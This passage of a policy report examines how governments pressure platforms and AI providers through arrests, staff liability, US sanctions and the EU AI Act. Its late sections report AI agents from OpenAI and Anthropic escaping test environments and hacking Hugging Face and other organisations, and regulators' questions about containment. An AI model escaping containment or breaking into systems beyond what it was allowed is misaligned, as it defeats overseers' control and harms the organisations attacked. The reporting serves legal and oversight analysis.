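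The two companies also faced different demands. France wanted Telegram to answer individual requests for IP addresses and phone numbers, which Telegram was already doing for India. Complying was easy and required no change to how the app worked for most people. X said in July 2025 that France had asked for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all posts, and that it had refused. Even an owner who expected to be arrested might well have refused that request, or at least held out longer.

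The cases of Durov and Musk are not enough to tell these four explanations apart, because each one fits both cases. Durov was in France, had French citizenship, lacked a powerful government willing to defend him, and could easily grant the request he faced. None of this was true of Musk. A case would be more informative if the police could reach the owner but his government took his side, or if an owner charged in his absence still gave in.

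### India's compliance officers

A government can make sure it has someone to prosecute by requiring companies to employ staff in the country. India's Information Technology Rules of 2021 require social networks with more than five million registered users in India to appoint a chief compliance officer, who must be a senior employee living there. If the company fails to take the legally required care over users' posts, that officer can be held liable in any resulting proceedings, after a chance to be heard. The company must also have a contact person available to police at all hours and an officer in India who handles complaints.

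The threat of prison comes from combining the rules, which set no prison term themselves, with other laws, especially section 69A of the Information Technology Act. That section lets the central government order platforms to block content and provides for up to seven years in prison for disobeying.

Twitter resisted at first and missed the May 2021 deadline for appointing permanent officers. The Indian government told a court that the company had therefore lost its legal immunity for users' posts. Police in the state of Uttar Pradesh summoned the head of Twitter India over a video that users had shared, but a court later quashed the summons. Twitter had made the appointments by August.

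In April 2023 Musk told the BBC that his company would obey Indian law rather than have its staff go to prison. In May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, X said the Indian government had ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts, including those of international news organisations. X complained that most of the orders did not identify any illegal post, but it hid the accounts from users in India, citing the risk of heavy fines and of prison for its local employees.

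In Brazil, by contrast, Moraes's threat to arrest X's representative led the company to close its office. X could have done the same in India. It may have judged that India would block the service soon afterwards, as Brazil did, and that the market was too large to lose. If so, liability for staff in India works partly because the government can also block the service. The threat to employees may still explain why X obeys within hours rather than weeks.

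X has fought back mainly in court. It sued over Sahyog, a portal the home ministry launched in October 2024 to let central agencies and state police send removal notices directly to platforms. The notices rely on section 79(3)(b) of the Act, under which a platform loses its immunity if it leaves up unlawful material after the government notifies it. X argued that this clause only describes when immunity ends and gives officials no power to order removals. It said officials had to use section 69A, which requires written reasons and review by a committee.

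Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to the portal on 24 September 2025. He held that X, as a foreign company, could not invoke the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to Indian citizens. He also called the portal an "instrument of public good". X appealed to a larger bench that November, and the outcome is unclear.

X's argument about the text was reasonable. A platform that ignores a Sahyog notice risks liability for the post, so in practice the notice works much like an order, but without section 69A's safeguards. The government partly conceded the point a month after the ruling, when it allowed only more senior officials to send notices and required them to give reasons. The ruling on free speech also leaves a gap, because the users whose posts disappear do have the constitutional right but may never see the notice, and so have little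 chance to challenge it.

### Britain's senior managers

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* makes managers liable for much less. When Ofcom demands information, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company then commits an offence by withholding the information or giving false answers, the manager is also guilty unless he or she took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Directors and managers can also be liable when the company commits an offence with their consent or through their neglect, including the offence of defying an Ofcom decision on certain child safety duties. The maximum sentence in both cases is two years.

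Ofcom does not appear to have used either power by early December 2026. It has mostly pursued small foreign companies, which are unlikely to give it the name of someone to prosecute. 4chan could have been prosecuted for ignoring Ofcom's questions, but Ofcom's fine ruled that out.

The power to prosecute is more credible against companies with managers in London, though the threat of a large fine already gives those companies a strong reason to answer the regulator.

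### The censorship objection

Threatening employees or owners with prison works whatever the state is demanding. In September 2021 Google and Apple removed an app that told voters which candidate had the best chance of beating Russia's ruling party, after Russian authorities threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. Allies of Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader, had made the app. Neither company would have removed it to avoid a fine it could easily pay.

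Durov has now faced criminal cases in both France and Russia. I Am Not The Product reports that Russia opened its case in February 2026, accusing him of facilitating terrorism through Telegram. Three weeks later Russians began to lose access to the app, according to network measurements described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Russia blocked Telegram* (2026). The Russian accusation resembles the French one in form, since both hold an owner responsible for users' crimes. Durov accuses France, too, of using criminal investigations "to suppress free speech and privacy".

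Defenders of these laws have good grounds to reject the claim that France set a dangerous example by arresting Durov. Three years earlier, Russia had threatened Google's and Apple's employees and India had written its rules, so authoritarian governments do not need a European precedent. The arrest may still make it harder for France to object the next time one of them jails a platform's manager.

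Another reply is that French judges are independent and Russian ones are not. The Paris prosecutors made a version of this argument when they cited the separation of powers in response to reports of the American refusal. Judicial independence protects a defendant much less against an investigation than against a wrongful conviction, and Telegram changed its policy because of the investigation. Durov paid €5 million in bail and spent more than a year under travel restrictions without any court deciding whether he had committed a crime.

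The more useful safeguard is to keep the offence narrow. A law that punishes managers only for defying a specific order, which they could first contest in court, is harder to use for censorship than one that punishes them for what users do. The British law comes closest to this, though nobody has yet tested it. It also helps to prosecute only over material that is illegal almost everywhere. The French case against X would be easier to defend if it covered only child abuse images and sexual deepfakes. Prosecutors have made Musk's objection more plausible by adding Holocaust denial, which is legal in the United States, and a politician's complaint about a biased algorithm.

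However, a narrow offence does not solve the problem with user data, because police investigating child abuse and police looking for a dissident send Telegram the same kind of request, for an IP address or a phone number. Telegram gave Indian authorities data on 23,535 users in 2024, and its published counts do not show what any of them had done.

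## When the company's home government takes its side

Elon Musk has a powerful government behind him, which Pavel Durov did not have when French police arrested him. Since July 2025 the United States has used tariffs, financial sanctions, visa bans and court filings against foreign authorities that enforce online speech rules on American platforms. Most of those authorities kept enforcing the rules. The European Commission is the most likely to have held back, though the evidence is press reports and suggestive timing.

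| Date | American measure | Target | What became of the measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 July 2025 | Visa revocations | Justice Moraes, several colleagues and family members | A US judge later called it close to the policy's legitimate purpose |
| 30 July 2025 | Financial sanctions | Moraes | Lifted on 12 December 2025 |
| 30 July 2025 | Extra 40% tariff | Brazilian goods | Narrowed in November 2025; lost its legal basis in February 2026 |
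| November 2025 | Request for an interview by a House committee | Australia's eSafety Commissioner | Unclear whether she gave one |
| 23 December 2025 | Visa bans | A former European commissioner and four campaigners | A US court suspended the underlying policy in July 2026 |
| April 2026 | Refusal to help a criminal investigation | French prosecutors | No reported change |
| 24 September 2026 | Application to join X's appeal | The Commission's €120 million fine | No reported ruling by early December |

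### Sanctions and tariffs on Brazil

On 9 July 2025 President Donald Trump threatened Brazil with a 50% tariff. In his letter to Brazil's president, he complained about the trial of Jair Bolsonaro, whom prosecutors accused of plotting a coup, and about secret court orders to American social networks. Three weeks later Trump added 40 percentage points to an existing 10% tariff but exempted several of Brazil's main exports, including aircraft, oil and orange juice.

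The US Treasury sanctioned Moraes on the same day under the Global Magnitsky programme, which is meant for foreigners involved in serious human rights abuses or corruption. These sanctions freeze any property under US jurisdiction and forbid Americans to do business with the person. They can hurt even someone who owns nothing in the United States, because foreign banks depend on the dollar system and may drop a sanctioned customer. The Treasury added Moraes's wife in September and removed both of them from the sanctions list on 12 December.

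Moraes had not changed course in the meantime. In September, a Supreme Court panel that included him convicted Bolsonaro and sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison. Two days before the United States lifted the sanctions, the lower house of Brazil's Congress voted to shorten the sentences of people convicted over the coup attempt, and American officials welcomed the vote. That may have been the concession Washington wanted, but it came from legislators and concerned a politician. The court made no concessions on platforms, and Rumble is still suspended.

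The tariff weakened because of events in the United States that had little to do with Brazilian judges. Trump exempted coffee, beef and other foods in November 2025, when Americans were complaining about grocery prices. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind this tariff and many others does not authorise tariffs. A separate US trade investigation, opened in July 2025, also covered Brazil's treatment of social media companies.

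Trump had tied Bolsonaro's trial, the platform orders and ordinary trade complaints together, so it was never clear what the court could have done to end the pressure. The court also could not have dropped the coup trial in exchange for lower tariffs without destroying its authority.

### Visa bans on officials and researchers

Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a visa policy in May 2025 against foreign officials who censor Americans. The fullest account of how he used it is *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), an opinion by Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. An internal memorandum listed examples of censorship, including fining platforms, detaining their employees for disobeying moderation demands, and threatening people with arrest over what they do on American platforms. Nearly every authority in this report could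 fit that description.

The US government first used the policy against Moraes and his colleagues in July. On 5 December the Commission fined X, and Rubio called the fine "an attack on all American tech platforms and the American people". On 23 December he used the same policy to bar five Europeans from the United States. None of them had official power, so they could not withdraw the fine. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had written to Musk in 2024 warning of penalties under European law. The other four ran groups that study or campaign against online abuse and disinformation.

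Imran Ahmed, one of the four, leads the Center for Countering Digital Hate and was living in the United States as a permanent resident. Rubio had found him deportable four days earlier, without notice, and Ahmed got a court order preventing his detention. His organisation still published its estimate of Grok's sexualised images the month after the ban.

Boasberg suspended the policy on 14 July 2026. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment because it punished foreigners who wanted platforms to moderate more, but not those who wanted them to moderate less. Government lawyers said the policy covered only people who helped foreign governments to censor, but they could not connect the four campaigners to any government's power.

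He accepted that Washington has a legitimate interest in acting against foreign officials who use state power to suppress protected speech in the United States, and thought that at least the Brazilian visa revocations fell within that interest. He considered Breton a closer case. He did not rule on any individual's visa. *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, a case page from the Knight Institute, which represents the researchers, shows that the two sides were still arguing in the autumn over what the suspension covers.

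The policy's best-documented effect is on researchers. The coalition that sued, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, suspended its in-person events in the United States. Some of its foreign members narrowed their research, stopped speaking publicly or made plans to leave. This could matter more to regulators than a ban on Breton does. Ofcom tested X's handling of hate and terror content with examples sent by outside organisations, and the Commission's data-access rules are useful only if researchers are willing to apply.

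In early 2026 the State Department pledged in a strategic plan to counter censorship of Americans through "visa and financial sanctions", so Washington could in principle also impose the same penalties on a European regulator as it did on Moraes.

### The request to join X's appeal

In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice announced that the United States wanted to support two of the three appeals against the €120 million fine, one by X's Irish subsidiary and X Holdings and the other by Musk. The announcement does not mention the third appeal, by X.AI Holdings.

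The EU's General Court lets an outsider join a case only if it can show an interest in the result, which the EU courts generally take to mean a direct interest in whether the challenged decision stands. The Justice Department says it wants any judgment to respect the usual limits on a state's jurisdiction and not to harm American digital companies. That may not be enough, because much of what it describes is an interest in the court's reasoning. In 2017 the same court refused to let the United States join Apple's appeal against an order to pay Ireland up to €13 billion in back taxes, and the EU's highest court upheld the refusal the next year.

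No decision on the new application had been reported by early December 2026. If the court admits it, the United States could argue in support of X and Musk but could not ask for anything beyond what they have requested.

Brett Shumate, an assistant attorney general, accused the Commission of reaching "American companies not present or operating within its jurisdiction". X has a subsidiary in Dublin and tens of millions of European users, so that description hardly fits the service, though it may fit the parent companies. The department's objection to how the Commission defined X's provider is stronger. American law, like many other legal systems, generally does not hold shareholders responsible for what their company does. The Commission held Musk personally liable and reserved the right to measure the fine against the turnover of everything he controls. If the court approves that approach,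 the maximum fine for a small platform could depend on its owner's other businesses.

The Commission publicly stood by its position. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens and that trade talks with Washington would not suffer. They add that the Justice Department's intervention was its second for a Musk company in three months. In July it had sought to join a case over the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre in Mississippi.

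### Suing the regulator in an American court

Companies themselves have also tried to stop foreign regulators. 4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American message board, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025, asking a judge to declare that Ofcom could not apply Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* to them.

The obstacle was the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, the American law that protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits unless an exception applies. The two companies relied on the exception for commercial activity, which covers a state that acts as a business might, for example by buying goods or issuing bonds. Judge Rudolph Contreras held that Ofcom had acted as a regulator, since private businesses do not demand risk assessments under threat of a fine. He dismissed the case on 15 September 2026.

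The judge said 4chan and Kiwi Farms had sought to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violate the First Amendment. 4chan can still raise that question if Ofcom tries to collect its fines in the United States.

As the section on 4chan's fines explained, American courts may refuse to enforce foreign judgments that conflict with the Constitution or that punish a wrong against a foreign state. Both rules rest on the fact that a foreign judgment has no force in the United States until an American court enforces it. A judge who ordered 4chan to pay for breaking a British speech rule would be using American state power against speech, and the First Amendment restricts that use. The rule on penal judgments, which is older and unrelated to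 speech, holds that one country's courts don't carry out another's punishments.

A federal statute, the SPEECH Act of 2010, bars American courts from recognising a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost in an American court anyway. Ofcom's fines are not defamation judgments, so 4chan would have to rely on the older rules made by judges.

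Rumble sued Moraes in Florida in February 2025 together with Trump Media, the president's company, whose social network uses Rumble's technology. Within days the judge denied them an emergency order because they did not have to obey Moraes's orders in the United States. He had not served those orders through the procedure that treaties require, and nobody had tried to enforce them there.

In June 2026 the US judge hearing Rumble and Trump Media's suit against Moraes refused to rule against him by default and let Brazil's federal legal office take part, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Justiça dos EUA nega julgamento à revelia de Moraes e autoriza AGU* (2026). Law360's *Judge Allows Brazil To Join Trump Suit Against Justice* adds that she put off deciding on Brazil's request to dismiss the case. Lopez's *Trump Media and Rumble Refuse to Drop Their US Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the companies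 opposed dismissal in July. No later ruling has come to light.

Moraes may be more exposed than Ofcom. The US Supreme Court held in 2010 that the immunity statute covers foreign states and their agencies but not individual officials, whose protection depends on older case law. Under that case law, judges take the State Department's view seriously, and the current department revoked Moraes's visa. Brazil's best argument is probably that the state is the real defendant, because a judge can order a platform to block accounts only on the state's behalf. If the court agrees, the result should resemble Ofcom's.

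### Bills that would remove immunity

Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, wants Congress to change the law under which his clients lost. The GRANITE Act is before both houses (H.R. 10174 and S. 5478), and the HOMEFRONT Act is before the House (H.R. 10309). According to Byrne's description, which Tsai reproduces, each bill would strip foreign censors of immunity and let Americans they target sue them in federal court. Neither had become law by early December. If they don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

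A Wyoming lawmaker introduced a state version of GRANITE for the 2026 session. It is unclear whether the bill passed, but a state law of this kind would do little alone. The federal statute governs when anyone can sue a foreign government, in state as well as federal courts, so a Wyoming judge would have to dismiss a claim against Ofcom for the same reason Contreras did.

Even a federal law would leave practical problems. In 2006 an American appeals court dismissed Yahoo's suit against two French groups that had won an order over Nazi memorabilia on its auction site. The groups were private and had no immunity, but several judges thought the case was premature because nobody was trying to enforce the order in America. A new statute could address the timing problem by defining the demand itself as an injury.

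Collecting damages would be harder. A company that won a judgment against Ofcom would need to find Ofcom property for a court to seize in the United States, where there is probably very little. It could take the judgment to Britain, but a court there would have no more reason to enforce it than an American court has to enforce Ofcom's fines. Congress also has good reason to hesitate, because other countries could retaliate by removing immunity from American agencies, which impose large penalties on foreign banks and manufacturers.

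Legal bills could still deter Ofcom from issuing formal notices if each one brought an American lawsuit. This would affect small cases most, because a regulator is more likely to accept the expense for a platform with millions of users than for a message board.

### Did any authority give way?

| Authority | What it did after the American pressure began | Possible effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil's Supreme Court | Convicted Bolsonaro and kept Rumble suspended | None visible on platforms |
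| European Commission | Fined X, opened the Grok case, then accepted X's action plan | Press reports of a delayed decision; a fine well below the maximum |
| Ofcom | Fined 4chan £520,000 while 4chan's lawsuit was pending | Has not tried to collect in America or to block 4chan |
| eSafety | Won a A$650,000 penalty against X and sued Telegram | None visible |
| French prosecutors | Asked judges to charge Musk within weeks of the American refusal | Less access to evidence held in the United States |

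In November 2025, Jim Jordan, the chairman of the US House Judiciary Committee, asked Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, for an interview. His committee has little power to compel a foreign official to attend, and her office has shown no sign of caution in its later cases. eSafety's clearest retreat, over the Wakeley video, came in June 2024, before Trump returned to office, and a judge's reading of Australian law explains it well enough.

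By the end of October 2025, Ofcom had fined only one company, 4chan, under the British Act. A year later it had fined eleven, so 4chan's lawsuit did not discourage it from issuing fines. But American law has affected collection, and Ofcom's chief executive has admitted that foreign courts may put some of the money out of reach. It is harder to say whether American politics is why Ofcom has never asked a court to block 4chan, because it has not asked to block anyone else either.

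The Commission's case is difficult to judge. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the Commission had delayed its decision on X while negotiating with the United States over tariffs. The two sides set out their trade deal in August, and the decision followed in December, 14 months after X had replied to the charges. The New York Times had reported in April that the fine could exceed $1 billion, but it was about $140 million.

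This evidence does not prove that Trump's threats reduced the fine. The larger figure came from unnamed sources and may have covered alleged breaches that the Commission had not yet decided. A regulator enforcing a new law for the first time also has reasons unrelated to such threats to be careful and lenient, because a court will examine everything it did. The delay is easier to attribute to trade than the amount is, because it was reported at the time and the later dates are consistent with that explanation.

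The Commission did not back down after the fine. It opened the Grok case in January 2026, a month after the visa bans. Enforcement against other American companies also continued. BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026) links to a report that Google had received a $463 million fine over location data, two days before the Justice Department's announcement. The Commission's only later step that looks lenient was accepting X's action plan over the objections of national regulators.

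This could be because the Commission negotiates the EU's trade deals as well as enforcing the DSA, so it can weigh a fine on X against a tariff on European cars. Moraes, Ofcom, eSafety and the French prosecutors do not negotiate trade. When tariffs on coffee hurt Brazilian farmers, Moraes could not bargain for their removal.

Canada offers some support for this. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on large digital companies, and the Canadian government dropped the tax two days later. Ministers controlled both the tax and the talks. The comparison is imperfect because a tax is easier to give up than a court case, but the episode shows how fast American pressure can work on people who are free to make a deal.

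This evidence is also biased, because a regulator that decides not to open a case for fear of retaliation leaves no record of that decision. The public cases are those in which the regulator was willing to go ahead, so they probably understate how much enforcement the United States has deterred.

### Whose rules should apply

The American argument begins with where the speech takes place. If a foreign official can make an American company remove an American's lawful post from its servers, the post disappears for Americans too, although their own government could not have banned it. The Wakeley order would have had this effect, and Rumble makes the same complaint about Moraes, whose targets included a blogger living in the United States.

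A company also cannot easily follow the rules of every country where someone might open its site. It may find it cheaper to apply the strictest rules everywhere, in which case the least tolerant government decides what people in other countries can read there. Compliance is hardest for small services, which cannot afford lawyers in dozens of countries. On this view, a company with no staff, property or sales abroad does not accept a foreign government's authority just by putting a website online.

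Supporters of regulating foreign platforms argue that when a child in Leeds views pornography on an American site, the harm occurs in Britain. Governments set conditions for foreign cars, food and medicines sold to their residents, and the maker can comply or stay out of the market. Supporters see no reason to treat online services differently. They also argue that if American companies were subject only to American law wherever they operated, other democracies could not govern their own internet, and their voters have no say in what Congress decides.

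The United States sometimes acts on the same principle, that a state may decide the terms on which a foreign platform serves its people. It passed a law to force the sale of TikTok or end its distribution to Americans, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2025. The comparison is not exact, because that law was about Chinese ownership and data rather than particular posts.

Both arguments are persuasive in some cases, depending roughly on who loses access to the content. The American case is strong against an order that removes a post worldwide, but weak against the EU's fine on X, which concerned transparency rather than which posts X left up. According to a press report cited by Boasberg, the State Department itself had found "no evidence" that EU countries were stretching the DSA to censor online content. Ofcom's demands on 4chan fall in between, because they concern only British users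 but require an American company to do the work and pay a fine if it refuses.

The two sides are closer on blocking than their language suggests. Byrne writes of a British block on 4chan, "The UK has the sovereign right to do that", though he insists that his client has a right not to help. He objects to Britain giving orders to people in America, and British internet providers could block the site without any such orders.

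## What authorities can require of frontier AI providers, and the first tests

Legislators wrote most of the laws in these disputes for services that carry users' posts, so Ofcom could investigate only part of what Grok did. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws aimed at frontier AI providers, the companies that develop and supply the most capable general-purpose AI models. Of these laws, the EU's AI Act gives a regulator the strongest powers, which the European Commission has been able to use since 2 August 2026. The Commission has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

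### The Commission's powers over AI models

The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes these as risks of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The Commission says models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

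The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules. It prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, but the Commission says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

The Office's first formal power is to demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 92* lets the European Commission request access to source code. The detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also let it request a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves) and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators try.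 By comparison, eSafety's long dispute with X was over written answers to a list of questions.

Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission can then require a provider to meet its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is much more direct than suspending a platform under the DSA, which requires a court order. The AI Act requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. But the order binds only the provider, not network operators or app stores, and the penalty for ignoring it is a fine.

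In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market even before opening a case, if it has preliminary evidence of a breach. This power comes from procedural rules the Commission wrote in July, and the Act's articles on evaluations, measures and fines do not mention it. A company that had to cancel a launch would probably argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power that legislators had not granted. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it restrict a model, and that an interim order only imposes the restriction sooner.

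The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the same maximum applies whether a provider breaks the main rules, withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a required measure. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such limit. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent.

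The DSA's maximum fine, as a share of turnover, is twice that in Article 101 of the AI Act. The DSA also sets a rate for periodic penalties, while Article 101 only mentions them in passing. This could be a serious gap, because X relabelled its checkmark when it faced a deadline backed by periodic penalties.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must give it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

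The Commission may find it harder to staff this work than to justify it legally. In June 2026 the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Christoph cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

### The representative and the code of practice

Brazil and India gained leverage over platforms by requiring them to have someone in the country who could answer for them. The AI Act has a milder requirement. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it puts a model on the EU market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps it for ten years and deals with the AI Office. Open-source models are exempt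 unless they pose systemic risks.

If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. A defiant company could therefore lose its representative and be in further breach for not having one. Indian law threatens compliance officers with prison for what their companies do, but the Act does not threaten representatives this way.

The Commission has also endorsed a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted to explain how providers can meet their duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Euronews (2026) calls Meta the notable exception among leading Western labs. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on transparency and copyright. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's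 August 2025 list of signatories.

The Act binds a company whether or not it signs, so refusing to sign is not defiance. Signing still has some advantages. The Commission has said it will send more information requests to companies that have not signed, and it must take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

### State laws and proposals in Congress

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and is strictest for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

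The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion, or $1 million roughly every 40 minutes.

SB 53 is clearer than the EU's AI Act about unreleased models. It requires large developers to assess and manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of their models, as Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out. But SB 53 defines reportable incidents more narrowly than the EU's Act. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so a developer might not have to report an agent that hacked a company without hurting anyone.

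New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, each a tenth of what the legislature originally approved.

These penalties are small, but the states would have little trouble collecting them. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so California can sue them at home. None of the foreign regulators pursuing X or 4chan has that advantage. But the states may face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

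Three major proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and each would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
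| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could apply directly to an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems. But the proposal has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it passed.

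### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, which had escaped from a test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked three outside organisations (Fortune, 2026). Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with both companies that day. The Commission's enforcement powers began two days later.

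The Commission soon started to use its powers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that by early September the Commission had asked selected developers, which it did not name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some developers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

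According to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the hacks, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The European Commission says the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Virkkunen told the panel that day that the Office's first requests covered security, including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

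On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission can evaluate a model or demand changes without a formal investigation, but it needs one to impose a fine.

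The Commission's first DSA case against X took two years from opening to fine. At that pace, the Commission would decide the AI cases around the end of 2028, when OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have replaced the models involved several times.

Neither company has defied the Commission. Both signed the code, volunteered documents and answered the formal requests. These cases will therefore test how far the Act reaches before they test whether a frontier AI provider will obey it.

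### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The hacks happened during testing, but the Act's exemption for models that serve "the sole purpose of scientific research and development" is unlikely to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from liability, because they develop models to sell. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argued before the hacks that the exemption is narrow, since the Act distinguishes scientific research from work towards a product.

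A separate exemption helps them more. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. An agent in a test environment fits this description well if the company had not yet released the model. Even Apollo Research, which reads the Act broadly, accepts that it does not cover work before deployment, but argues that a company deploys a model as soon as its own staff start using it. If that is right, whether the exemption applies could depend on what else OpenAI and Anthropic were doing with these models when the models escaped.

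The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was operating outside a laboratory, but neither company intended its agent to get out, which weakens the argument that this was real-world testing.

A better argument for the Commission rests on the Act's systemic risk rules, which require providers to address risks that may arise from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the hacks could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, a company that sells an advanced model in the EU is responsible for careless testing of that model, even if it took place before the sale. Otherwise the reference to development would mean very little. A court might still object that a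 duty that begins with the sale cannot apply to earlier events.

The duty also concerns risks "at Union level", which is probably why the Commission asked whether the hacks had affected any organisations based in the EU.

Maarten Herbosch, a member of the scientific panel, takes a middle position in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026). He argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. That would be odd for a law on dangerous models, because a developer knows least about a model's capabilities before releasing it.

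### Three earlier tests

European regulators had already confronted AI companies under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law on personal data.

| Company | Tool | Time taken | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Italian order to stop processing users' data | 29 days from the order to the service's return | OpenAI made changes and Italy lifted the order |
| DeepSeek | Italian order to stop processing users' data | Two days from the first questions to the order | DeepSeek denied that European law applied to it |
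| Clearview AI | Fines and orders to delete data | More than four years since the first fine | No known payment to any EU regulator |

#### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and did not check users' ages. A bug had also recently exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing this data, so it blocked access from Italy.

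The Garante listed the changes it wanted on 11 April, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. The company now explained more clearly how it used personal data, and it gave people across Europe a form to object to the use of their data in training. It also asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or were at least 13 and had a parent's consent, though a child could easily get past this check by lying.

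OpenAI faced pressure beyond Italy's order. European privacy regulators had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT in mid-April, and other countries might have copied the order. Losing users across Europe would also have hurt OpenAI more than making the changes.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around blocks.

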